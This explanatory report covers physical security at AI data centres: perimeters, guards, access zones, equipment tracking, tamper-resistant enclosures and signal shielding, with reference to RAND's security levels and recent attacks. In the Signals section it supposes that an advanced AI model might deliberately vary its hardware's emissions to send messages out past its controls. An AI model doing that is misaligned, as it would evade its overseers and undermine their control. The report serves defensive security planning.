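# External and internal physical security controls in AI data centres

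## What AI data centres hold and what physical controls do

A data centre is a building or campus that houses large numbers of networked computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. An AI data centre houses specialised computers that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Physical security controls protect it with fences, guards, doors, locks, fire-resistant walls and flood barriers, rather than passwords, encryption and other software measures. External controls keep threats out of the building, while internal controls restrict what can move where inside it.

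External and internal physical controls protect both trained models, which are files that a thief can copy, and the machinery that trains them, which an attacker, a fire or a flood can wreck. A measure that protects one asset well may do nothing for the other, partly because the two are in different places.

### From the road to the chip

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the US think tank New America, lists five major components of any data centre, AI or otherwise: computing hardware, storage, network, power and cooling. A visitor arriving by road reaches them in roughly the reverse order.

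A fence with a vehicle gate and a guard post usually marks the edge of the site. The power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, between the fence and the building. A substation takes high-voltage electricity from the grid, and transformers step it down. Diesel generators, with their fuel tanks, take over in a power cut. Pipes carry heat out of the building to chillers or cooling towers, which release it into the air. Fibre-optic cables also cross this area, mostly underground. The computers cannot run for long without this equipment, and locks on the building's inner doors do not protect it.

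The building shell comes next and consists of the outer walls, roof, doors and loading dock. People enter through a lobby and equipment through the dock. Inside, the building has electrical rooms, batteries that supply power in an outage until the generators start, a room where the outside cables end, and stores for spare parts and discarded drives. The data hall holds the racks, which are steel frames or cabinets about two metres tall, filled with computers called servers. The servers contain accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. A model's files are stored on drives, and the servers load them into the accelerators' memory whenever the model runs.

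Most of the visible difference between an AI data centre and an ordinary one comes from power and heat. Lee notes that GPUs can draw much more electricity and give off more heat than the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. An ordinary rack might draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs in one rack, draws roughly 120. Air cannot easily remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid coolant to the chips, where it could leak within centimetres of the electronics. Such a rack costs millions of dollars, so a small fire or burst pipe can destroy far more value than it would in a hall of ordinary servers.

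About half of the more than 2,500 data centres in the United States in April 2024 were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, close to their users. Developers are now putting new AI sites, especially those for training, in more remote parts of states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, nearer to power plants. Guards can more easily notice a stranger on the empty roads around these sites, but the police and the fire brigade have further to travel.

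Lee distinguishes training data centres from inference data centres, which run finished models for users and can sit closer to cities. Model theft is a risk at both, because an inference site needs a complete copy of any model it runs. A developer that serves one model from ten sites therefore has ten copies to guard.

### Weights and infrastructure

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains their appeal to a thief largely by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who has the weights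 can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Unlike burglary, copying a model leaves the original in place and working, so nothing is missing, and the owner cannot get the copy back. RAND knows of one irreversible leak of a leading model, or two on a looser count, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND argues that this size helps defenders because such a large unauthorised transfer is easier to monitor or prevent. The argument works well for network connections but is much weaker against a person at the rack, since a drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still kept outside the data centre, on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers would probably scale this back.

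The other asset is the training infrastructure, which includes the AI chips, network, storage, power and cooling that training requires. A thief might steal some chips, but damage is the larger worry, and it may not be obvious. Someone who swaps a component or alters the cooling controls could make hardware wear out early while the data centre still looks healthy. Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more attractive as rivals draw level, because a state whose own models are just as good gains less by stealing weights and more by slowing a competitor. The incentive would be strongest once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, when a short delay might decide who leads. Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how short that delay could be, and the guesses in the talk range from days to months. The argument is based on incentives, and no observed case of such sabotage supports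 it.

Security engineers sort these harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability that it works when its owner needs it. Copying the weights breaches confidentiality, tampering with a server breaches integrity, and wrecking a substation reduces availability. More than one category can apply to the same asset. An intruder can corrupt or delete weights as well as copy them, and can alter infrastructure to steal weights, for example by hiding a bug in a network switch. RAND's report covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but not integrity or availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with the AI industry, adopts confidentiality,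 integrity and availability as objectives.

### What a control does

Physical controls can serve five functions. Lights and visible guards deter some people from trying to break in. Cameras and smoke detectors detect intruders and fires. Walls and locks delay intruders. Guards and sprinklers respond, and spare transformers and backup copies help the operator recover.

These functions depend on one another. A steel door that takes ten minutes to cut through will not stop an intruder if the alarm sounds only after the cutting is finished. An alarm that sounds when the cutting starts helps little if the guards are twenty minutes away. The operator needs timely detection, which means detecting the intruder early enough that the remaining delay exceeds the response time, the interval between the alarm and the arrival of people able to stop the intruder.

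An operator can rebuild a burnt data hall, at great expense, and resume training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) if the checkpoint survived the fire. But stolen weights cannot be made secret again, so protecting them depends almost entirely on catching the thief before the copy leaves.

The source of the threat matters as much as the asset. A hazard, such as a hurricane, a river flood or an electrical fault, does not adapt to defences. Engineers can estimate from past records how high a river rises once in a century and build a wall above that height. An adversary is a person or organisation that intends harm and does adapt. For example, a thief who faces a higher fence may bribe a technician instead. For this reason, RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another, such as physical access or the recruitment or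 coercion of staff.

Past records are also a less reliable guide to adversaries than to hazards such as fire. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Adversaries can also cause hazards deliberately, and a building that copes with an accidental fire in one room may not cope with fires that an arsonist has lit in three.

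An external control is a measure at or outside the building shell that keeps a threat from getting in. An internal control is a measure inside the shell that restricts what can move where. A perimeter fence is an external control against theft, and a rack lock is an internal one. For fire, a strip of cleared ground that keeps burning brush away from the walls is external, while a fire wall between the battery room and the data hall is internal. For flooding, a flood wall around the site is external and a watertight door between two rooms is internal. A few measures, such as a guard who patrols both sides of the shell, don't fit neatly into either category.

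### Security levels and where developers stand

How strong the controls must be depends on the expected attackers. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the most capable attacker that a system can likely withstand.

| Level | Attacker | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; more experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take what opportunity offers | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
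| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

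The levels are cumulative, and their physical measures range from those of an ordinary cloud provider's premises at SL1 to supervised access for everyone at SL5. Insiders are people with authorised access who misuse it, or whose access someone else uses. They first appear in the scale at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation at the top of the scale as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a state's infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND therefore makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for lower levels, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet build one. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or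 2029.

The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on physical intrusion and the recruitment of staff, so the parts of the scale that cover physical security have the weakest support.

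The levels measure only resistance to theft, so a site could meet every requirement of SL5 and still stand on a flood plain. An older scale from the Telecommunications Industry Association covers some of the other risks. It grades data centres from Tier 1 to Tier 4, mainly by how well their design, power and cooling keep them running, so a high tier is no evidence that a site could keep its weights from an intelligence agency.

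Outsiders can only estimate which level the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have reached. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most were between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. In a separate report on protecting the research insights behind AI models, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from after April 2026, places frontier companies at broadly SL3. It credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run, and with progress towards another, a cap on outgoing data.

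The most recent evidence is Anthropic's own account, as reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document. Anthropic designed its protections for weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. It says no frontier developer, including itself, can yet withstand such attackers. These protections fit RAND's SL3 against outsiders but may fall short of it against insiders, whom SL3 also covers.

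We can learn little about gates and doors from this. None of the ten controls the blogger lists from Anthropic's appendix on weight security is a guard, a wall or a rack lock. They include two-party approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic also expects securing the weights to get harder as it takes on computing capacity from several providers whose security varies in maturity. The provider usually runs the fence and the front door in a rented data centre, but the estimates above are of the developer's security.

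## External controls on the site and building

An AI developer that rents space in a data centre depends on the operator's choice of site, fence and guards, and may know little about them. In *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, the UK government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises such customers to ask which threats the operator designed its measures against. It also recommends getting the details under a non-disclosure agreement before signing a contract, and visiting the building.

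NPSA's advice to operators depends on how the attacker works. Operators facing a forcible attack, such as terrorism or a raid by thieves, should deter attackers with visibly strong security, detect them as early as possible and delay them until help arrives. For espionage, NPSA recommends placing barriers, access checks and detection as close to the asset as possible. It puts little weight on delay, because an undetected spy can take their time. External controls therefore matter most against attackers who want to damage or steal equipment. They do less against spies, though a good fence can force a spy to use the gate, where staff can check passes.

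### The site and its neighbours

A buyer of land for a data centre has to consider the neighbouring properties as well as flood and storm risk. Someone in a tall building across the road can watch the guards' routine, and an explosion at a nearby fuel depot could do as much damage as an attack. The choice of site also largely determines how much land the operator controls. In *Data center security*, a report for the data centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, Ascierto and Traver (2021) rate the ability to keep risks away as high at the dedicated sites of large cloud companies and low at shared buildings, which are often near cities and have many customers' staff coming and going.

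Open land also gives stand-off distance, the gap between the building and the nearest point that an unsearched vehicle can reach. It mainly protects against bombs. As a rule, the distance at which a blast produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the charge's weight, so a bomb twice as far away must be eight times as heavy to produce the same pressure. An operator in a city, with a public pavement ten metres from the wall, has to strengthen the wall instead. Stand-off barely slows a person, who can run 100 metres in under half a minute, and it doesn't protect against drones.

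Operators differ on how much they disclose about their locations. Amazon does not publish the addresses of its data centres, while Google lists the places where it has them. Ascierto and Traver lean towards concealment, arguing that risk grows with public awareness, and their list of site measures includes having no sign with the organisation's name. NPSA, by contrast, wants would-be attackers to see strong security. An operator can partly do both by putting an unmarked building behind a formidable fence, but passers-by will guess that something valuable is inside.

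Concealment probably deters casual vandals and few others. Ascierto and Traver concede that people can often find data centre locations on the internet. In April 2021, according to GigaLaw's *FBI says man plotted to bomb Amazon Web Services data center*, the FBI accused a Texas man of planning to bomb one of Amazon's sites in Virginia. Amazon's secrecy had not kept him from choosing a target. According to HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged*, he was stopped because a member of the public reported his online posts and the person he tried to get explosives from was an undercover FBI employee. A large AI campus is also hard to hide after public planning hearings and years of construction.

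### Fences and fence sensors

A fence keeps out people who would otherwise wander in by mistake, so anyone inside it without a pass is probably there on purpose. But a fit intruder can climb or cut ordinary chain-link in well under a minute, and taller mesh topped with razor wire may take a few minutes. Under LPS 1175, a British test standard, testers attack a fence, door or wall with one of eight sets of tools, labelled A to H, to see whether it holds for 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. A fence rated C5 resists tool set C for five minutes, but it may resist heavier tools for much less time.

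Those minutes are useful only if someone has detected the intrusion and someone else is on the way. An unstaffed site with a fence is close to the worst case. One example is the electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data centre. Prosecutors say that a 23-year-old man broke in early on 21 June 2026 and put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker, where it exploded and caught fire. The man, who was severely burned, called 911 himself, according to Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026). Focal News mentions neither a motive nor an outage at the data centre. He has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027, according to Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted on Arson and Weapons Charges in SRP Substation Bombing* (2026).

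Perimeter sensors can warn of an intruder. *Perimeter Intruder Detection*, published by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, divides them into sensors on the fence, sensors in the ground and free-standing sensors that cover an area above ground. A fence sensor detects someone cutting, climbing or lifting the fence. A free-standing microwave sensor fills a strip of ground with an invisible beam. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that an intruder can only guess where such a beam begins, whereas the visible wires of a taut-wire fence show its detection zone. Some high-security sites combine two types of sensor so that a method of evading one is unlikely to work on the other.

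All of these sensors also react to harmless things such as wind, animals and swaying plants, which set off nuisance alarms. A fault can set off a false alarm with no outside cause. According to Campus Security Today's *Reducing Nuisance Alarms* (2022), these alarms usually lead staff to assume that alarms are false and to ignore real ones. Turning down the sensitivity reduces the alarms but lets more intruders through. NPSA therefore measures both the detection rate and the false alarm rate in its sensor trials, which last 250 to 254 days (*Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems (PIDS) Evaluation Schemes*), long enough to include a good deal of bad weather.

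Even a sensor system that meets a respectable standard can produce frequent unwanted alarms on a long fence. *Intrusion Detection* (2018), a specification for US Department of Veterans Affairs buildings, allows one false alarm per sensor zone every 30 days and, in the first 60 days of use, one nuisance alarm per zone every seven days. Meta announced a 2,250-acre AI campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in 2024. If that land were square, its fence would be about 12 kilometres long, or 120 zones of 100 metres each. A system that only just met the specification would produce about four false alarms and 17 nuisance alarms a day, or nearly one an hour. Guards who repeatedly find deer instead of intruders may respond more slowly to later alarms.

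Part of the remedy is to choose sensors that suit local conditions. The NRC advises choosing them section by section, considering the fence, soil type, blowing sand and drainage. The rest is to check each alarm quickly, mostly with cameras.

### Vehicle barriers and the gate

A truck can flatten an ordinary fence and carry far more explosive than a person can. Operators stop trucks with bollards, concrete blocks, ditches and banks of earth. An American standard, ASTM F2656, rates such barriers by crash test. An M50 barrier stops a 6,800-kilogram truck travelling at 50 miles per hour, and an M30 barrier stops the same truck at 30. The suffix P1 means the truck's load got no more than a metre past the barrier. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the M50 truck hits with nearly three times the energy of the M30 truck. Sharp bends in the approach road force drivers to slow down, so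 they are a cheap alternative to a stronger barrier.

A barrier's crash rating does not cover a truck heavier than the rating specifies, or a second truck that follows the first through the gap. A barrier also does not stop a driver who gets out and walks. Ascierto and Traver order their measures from basic to advanced, and retractable bollards come last on the list for the site, far after gates and cameras, so many ordinary data centres presumably do without them. Google publicly describes vehicle barriers, fencing and alarms at its data centres, and Microsoft describes tall steel and concrete fences around the whole perimeter, with one well-defined point of entry.

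Guards at the site entrance detect people who have no business there. At the stricter end, Ascierto and Traver recommend that guards check the boot and underside of every vehicle, have visitors park at a remote guardhouse and escort them from there, and reject unannounced deliveries. A pair of barriers, with only one open at a time, stops a vehicle from following another through. Guards can hold a vehicle for as long as they like, but a queue of impatient drivers puts pressure on them to hurry, and an intruder with someone else's genuine pass may get through all of these checks.

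### Lights, cameras and guards

Ascierto and Traver count cameras among the basic measures. A camera detects an intruder only if a guard is looking at the right screen or software picks out the movement, and guards quickly tire of watching screens. Cameras are more dependable for checking other alarms, since a guard can see within seconds whether a person or a deer has shaken the fence. Infrared cameras work in the dark, though fog and heavy rain shorten their range. Lighting helps both guards and ordinary cameras see, but neither lights nor cameras physically delay an intruder. NPSA adds in *Threat Information* that a tracking system can help the response force after the first detection, when the intruder has left the fence and could be anywhere on the site.

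Guards are the external control that can stop a person, but they are expensive. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for shifts, holidays and sickness. Unarmed guards can challenge a trespasser and call the police, but they cannot do much against armed raiders. Ascierto and Traver treat armed guards and drills for responding to a shooting as steps beyond the basics. Guards also hold keys and know the site's routine, so an attacker may be able to get in by bribing or threatening one.

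### Walls, roof and openings

The building shell usually delays an intruder for longer than the fence. Reinforced concrete can resist hand tools for many minutes, while the thin metal panels of a warehouse may resist them for only one or two. Few intruders will attack a concrete wall if there is an easier way in. Ascierto and Traver give the example of an intruder who bypasses the fingerprint reader on a computer room by throwing a brick through a plain glass window. They recommend critical rooms without windows, exit doors without outside handles and loading dock doors that open only from inside. The strictest operators might also line the outer walls with aramid, the fibre used in bulletproof vests. Air-cooled buildings also need bars or mesh over their large vents. These barriers don't detect intruders, so doors and hatches need alarms too.

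Roof security is easy to neglect because designers mainly expect a roof to keep out rain. In August 2025, members of the Dutch group Geef Tegengas got onto the roof of a Microsoft data centre near Middenmeer and lit flares, while others blocked access to the site. They were protesting against the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's servers. Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* (2025) mentions neither damage nor entry to the rooms below. Still, the activists had passed every external control except the roof itself, and many data centres keep cooling equipment on their roofs.

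Some AI data centres have weaker exteriors because companies are rushing to build them. In 2025, Meta began housing AI servers in large weatherproof tents, which go up faster than buildings. A knife can cut through a tent wall, so fences, sensors and guards have to provide nearly all the protection that concrete would otherwise give.

### AI campuses and their construction

The size of an AI campus helps its defenders in some ways. A square site with four times the area has only twice the length of fence, and the extra land gives more stand-off distance. An intruder may need ten minutes to walk from the fence to the nearest building. But a guard at one corner of a 3.5-square-mile square would need more than six minutes to drive to the opposite corner at 40 kilometres per hour, even on a straight road. Some operators may find it cheaper to send a camera drone to each alarm, which Ascierto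 and Traver list among the more advanced measures.

More of the valuable equipment is also outdoors. Ascierto and Traver suggest concrete walls around cooling towers and critical electrical plant. That is practical for a few cooling towers, but less so for a large AI campus, which has acres of transformers, generators and chillers, because the chillers need free airflow. The operator may not own the substation, either. The one in Mesa belongs to a utility, the Salt River Project, so the data centre's operator could not post a guard inside the fence without the utility's agreement.

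External controls are weakest during construction, which lasts for years on a large campus. Meta expected up to 5,000 workers at the peak of construction in Louisiana. If they came two to a car and guards spent two minutes searching each car, the searches would take more than 80 hours of work every morning. In practice, guards can check passes and search a sample of cars. Developers open these campuses in stages, so the operator also needs a second fence, with its own gate, between the halls that are running and those still being built.

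Thieves steal materials meant for data centres, which delays projects but does not threaten AI models. On 31 July 2026, police in Loudoun County, Virginia, answered a report of a burglary at a data centre construction site just before 12:30 a.m. The next day they stopped a hired van carrying about $100,000 of copper wire and arrested three men (Oladimeji, *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*, 2026). Investigators near Chicago had earlier recovered two trailers with $1.3 million of data centre supplies, one load stolen in Alabama and the other in Florida (Al Bawaba, *Thieves are targeting AI data center construction sites for copper*, 2026).

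A spy among the workers would be a more serious problem, because builders can hide devices inside walls, where guards won't see them later. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow, and it eventually had American workers replace the top floors. The US government now requires a construction security plan for rooms that will hold classified intelligence. Ascierto and Traver complain that data centre owners often add security almost as an afterthought once the building is up, which is too late to supervise the builders.

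### Opposition, threats and attacks

Most people who oppose data centres do so lawfully, over electricity bills, water, noise and land. They are numerous and often successful. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) cites the research project Data Center Watch, which counted at least 75 US projects that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. A developer who chooses a site despite strong local opposition may face years of demonstrations at the gate, and guards there need training to deal with protesters as well as intruders.

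The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) analysed social media posts from July 2025 to July 2026 and found hundreds with threatening language, a small fraction of all the criticism. The direct threats of violence were mostly against infrastructure rather than people. Such posts are poor evidence of what anyone will do, although one man's posts led to the discovery of the 2021 plot.

Attacks on data centres have been few, and their results have varied widely. Ascierto and Traver (2021) reported that Uptime Institute had recorded no outages from sabotage in 27 years of collecting incident reports, though some of the many human errors in those reports might have been deliberate. A fence and a few guards can't be expected to hold off a riot like the one during Nepal's 2025 unrest, when demonstrators set fire to the Satungal data centre in the most destructive recent attack (The Soufan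 Center, 2025).

In July 2026 members of Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with hydrogen peroxide and acetic acid at a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. The building was still under construction, and the activists said the mixture would corrode its concrete and steel, according to ServerNews' *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026). Stand-off distance would have helped more than razor wire, because attackers can throw balloons over a fence without climbing it.

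Accounts differ on how a shooting threat reached a data centre campus run by QTS in Fayetteville, Georgia, on 18 November 2026. WSB-TV's *Shooting threat called in at Georgia data center facility* (2026) reports that someone phoned it in, while Focal News' *Fayetteville police probe shooting threat found at QTS data center* (2026) reports that someone found a note on the campus. A phone call can come from anywhere, but a note on the campus would suggest that its writer had got past the gate, perhaps with a valid pass. Managers evacuated part of the site, and police found no credible threat.

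Better external controls may also move attacks elsewhere. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), a study of how AI could lead to political violence, argues that attackers turn to softer targets as companies protect their executives and premises. Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* applies the argument to data centres, where the softer targets are substations, transmission lines, cooling systems, contractors and access roads. Local officials are exposed too. In April 2026 someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" (Miami Herald, *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads*, 2026).

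The evidence for displacement is suggestive at best. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a group that blacked out part of Berlin in 2026 by burning power cables, and the alleged sabotage of electrical facilities near Bourges in France, which cut power to arms factories. Neither attack was on a data centre's own supply, and nobody has shown that the attackers considered a better-guarded target first. The location of the Mesa bomb is consistent with displacement, but the motive is unknown, so the bomb may be unrelated. Lubrano adds that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, so nobody can say how often they happen or whether fences have shifted them to other targets.

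Operators can assume, when planning security, that equipment outside the fence is easier to reach than equipment inside. Ascierto and Traver recommend that guards watch the power, water and communications equipment beyond the perimeter. The Counter Extremism Project wants operators, utilities and local police to share information, since each may see only part of an approaching attack. It also warns against treating lawful opponents as suspects, which could convince some of them that peaceful protest is useless.

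## Internal controls on the movement of people, equipment and signals

A technician with a valid pass and a job to do can get through every external control. Internal controls limit which rooms the technician can enter and what they can bring in or take out. Guards can question people and search bags, but radio signals pass unnoticed through ordinary walls, so the walls must be built to block them.

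Each control needs a boundary with few openings, a rule about what may pass through them and, ideally, a record of what did. The record matters because insiders often have permission to be where they are. A lock doesn't stop a dishonest employee who is authorised to open it, but someone reviewing its log may notice that the employee opened a rack that had nothing wrong with it.

### People

Operators usually divide a building into nested zones, each with a shorter access list than the one outside it. A typical sequence is the lobby, the offices, the data hall, a cage around one customer's racks, and the rack itself. Each list should include only people whose current work requires them to enter that zone, so an electrician might have access to the battery room but not the data hall. The lists tend to grow because managers add people who need access but forget to remove those who have changed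 jobs.

Customers in a shared building have to limit access to their own equipment in the data hall, however secure the building is, according to NPSA's *Data centre security for users further information*. NPSA also advises strict control of meet-me rooms, where telecommunications companies connect to each other's networks, because engineers from many companies have good reasons to enter these rooms and a stranger attracts little attention.

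An ordinary badge reader checks the badge but doesn't count the people who walk through the door. An access control vestibule, also called a mantrap, does both, using a small space between two interlocking doors. The inner door opens only after the outer one has closed, sensors have confirmed that only one person is inside, and that person has passed a second check, such as a fingerprint scan. If this takes 15 seconds per person, a shift of 60 people needs 15 minutes to get in. Emergency exits have to open in a fire, so operators also need alarms and cameras on those doors.

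Anti-passback software rejects a badge at the entrance to a zone if the badge has already been used to enter and not yet to leave. This stops people from going in and passing their badge back to someone else, but not from lending it for the day. In 2024, US prosecutors accused a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets. They said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. Anti-passback would have allowed that scan because Ding's badge was not already inside, but a fingerprint reader would probably have rejected it.

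Visitors and contractors who are not on the access list need an escort. The escort has to understand the work well enough to notice when they do something outside the job, because plugging in a storage drive can look much like plugging in a diagnostic cable.

Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must be present for an entry or an action, so an insider needs an accomplice or an inattentive partner. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests rotating such duties to make collusion harder, and Thiergart and colleagues build on that guidance. Suppose two of 100 technicians work for the same spy agency. If they can choose their partners, they can work together every day. If software pairs all 100 at random for each shift, they will be partners about once in 99 shifts, or roughly once every five months, so rotation delays collusion but doesn't prevent it.

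The last barrier is the cage or rack lock. Rack doors are usually thin steel, perforated for airflow, so they delay a determined thief for only a minute or two. An electronic lock is more useful for recording which badge opened which rack, and for how long, than for delaying a thief. The operator can also limit a badge to the rack that needs repair. A mechanical lock keeps no record, and one key may open many racks.

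### Equipment and storage media

Equipment enters through the loading dock. A secure dock has an outer door for the truck and an inner door that stays shut while staff check the delivery against the order, compare serial numbers, look for broken seals and unpack the goods. The strictest sites also test for tampering. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them, and to inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

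Asset tracking records the location of every server, accelerator and drive, and staff check this record against the racks. A serial-number sticker is weak evidence that the listed server is there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case from 2026 in which US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real servers had gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering and verify the credentials of the people showing them round.

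*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes basic serial numbers as not robust against an adversary. A thief could exploit this weakness to hide a theft from the owner. A better check is to have each accelerator prove its identity with a secret key stored in the chip. Scher and Thiergart think many AI chips can already do something like this, though it is unclear how well it would withstand an attack.

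A personal phone can carry malicious software into a data centre and photographs or files out, and it can connect a supposedly isolated computer to the mobile network. Strict sites make staff leave phones and smartwatches in lockers outside. A partial ban is not enough, because staff can copy files onto any storage media that are still allowed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied classified files in a secure facility in Iraq onto a rewritable disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music.

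Some intruders leave a spying device behind. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on model weights, lists the placing of portable devices among physical attacks on AI systems. Security staff sweep for these devices with radio receivers and detectors that find electronic components even when they are switched off. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) brought equipment home from the US embassy in Moscow, X-rayed it and found Soviet bugs inside 16 typewriters. The Soviets had been able to switch the bugs off during searches. A data hall is harder to sweep than an office, because a component detector will react to every server in it. Comparing each rack with photographs of its approved layout may work better, though it will not reveal a device hidden inside a server.

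Failed drives need as much care as working ones, since a drive that no longer starts may still contain readable data. Operators can encrypt every drive, so that its contents are useless without the key, and shred failed drives on site in front of a witness. When Morgan Stanley, a US bank, closed two data centres in 2016, it instead hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. Some of the drives ended up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them, and the bank paid a $35 million penalty in 2022. Accelerators are less of a problem, because their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

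Guards who search people and bags at the exit are much more likely to find stolen accelerators than stolen data, because a one-terabyte memory card is the size of a fingernail and contains very little metal. For data, it is safer to keep blank storage out and block the ports where someone could plug it in.

Enclosures can protect equipment that the operator cannot watch all the time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which react. A tamper-responsive enclosure might have a fine wire mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a circuit that erases the secret keys or permanently disables the accelerator.

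Such enclosures already protect small devices that store encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices with the top rating under the US standard. They knew of no public record of anyone breaking those four, although someone broke an older IBM device. A modern accelerator is much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through air holes or coolant pipes. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is hard to estimate.

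Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler but work only if someone inspects them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes routine inspection of a random sample. If someone has opened 1 percent of a large number of enclosures, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one opened enclosure. If they have opened only one enclosure out of 10,000, the chance falls to 3 percent. Sampling therefore suits an arms control inspector looking for widespread cheating, but it is a poor defence against a thief who needs only one server with a copy of the weights.

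### Signals

Changing currents in a server produce faint radio waves and small fluctuations on the power line, and a spy with sensitive equipment may be able to reconstruct some of the server's data from them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and the measures against it. The main measure is shielding, which encloses a room or rack in continuous metal, with filters on the power lines and metal seals around the doors. The metal has to be continuous because a small gap can undo much of the benefit.

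Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks in Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the systems with direct access to protected weights. The shielding must reduce signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. It is meant to guard against spies and against an advanced AI model that might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The group has not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. The answer affects cost because coolant and cables have to pass through the shield.

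Cables also need protection where they leave the secure area. A protected distribution system runs them through hardened pipes with alarms that go off if someone opens or disturbs the pipe. US rules for classified rooms require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires it for all traffic from Weight Enclaves. This protects the traffic if the encryption is flawed, but it doesn't stop someone from sending weights out through an approved connection. The draft relies on a physical cap on outgoing data to address that risk.

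### One repair, step by step

The controls work together during a routine repair. Suppose monitoring software detects a failing accelerator in rack 41 of a data hall with strict controls. Accelerators are usually fixed to a board or tray, so a technician will replace the whole assembly.

| Step | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports the fault | No entry without a repair ticket | Rack, server and serial number of the failed unit |
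| Technician requests badge access | A manager checks the access list and approves a time slot | Names of technician and manager, time slot |
| Technician leaves phone in a locker | Ban on personal devices | Locker number, result of any search |
| Technician enters the hall | Vestibule with badge and fingerprint checks | Badge number, time and photograph |
| A colleague follows through the vestibule | Two-person rule | Second badge number and time |
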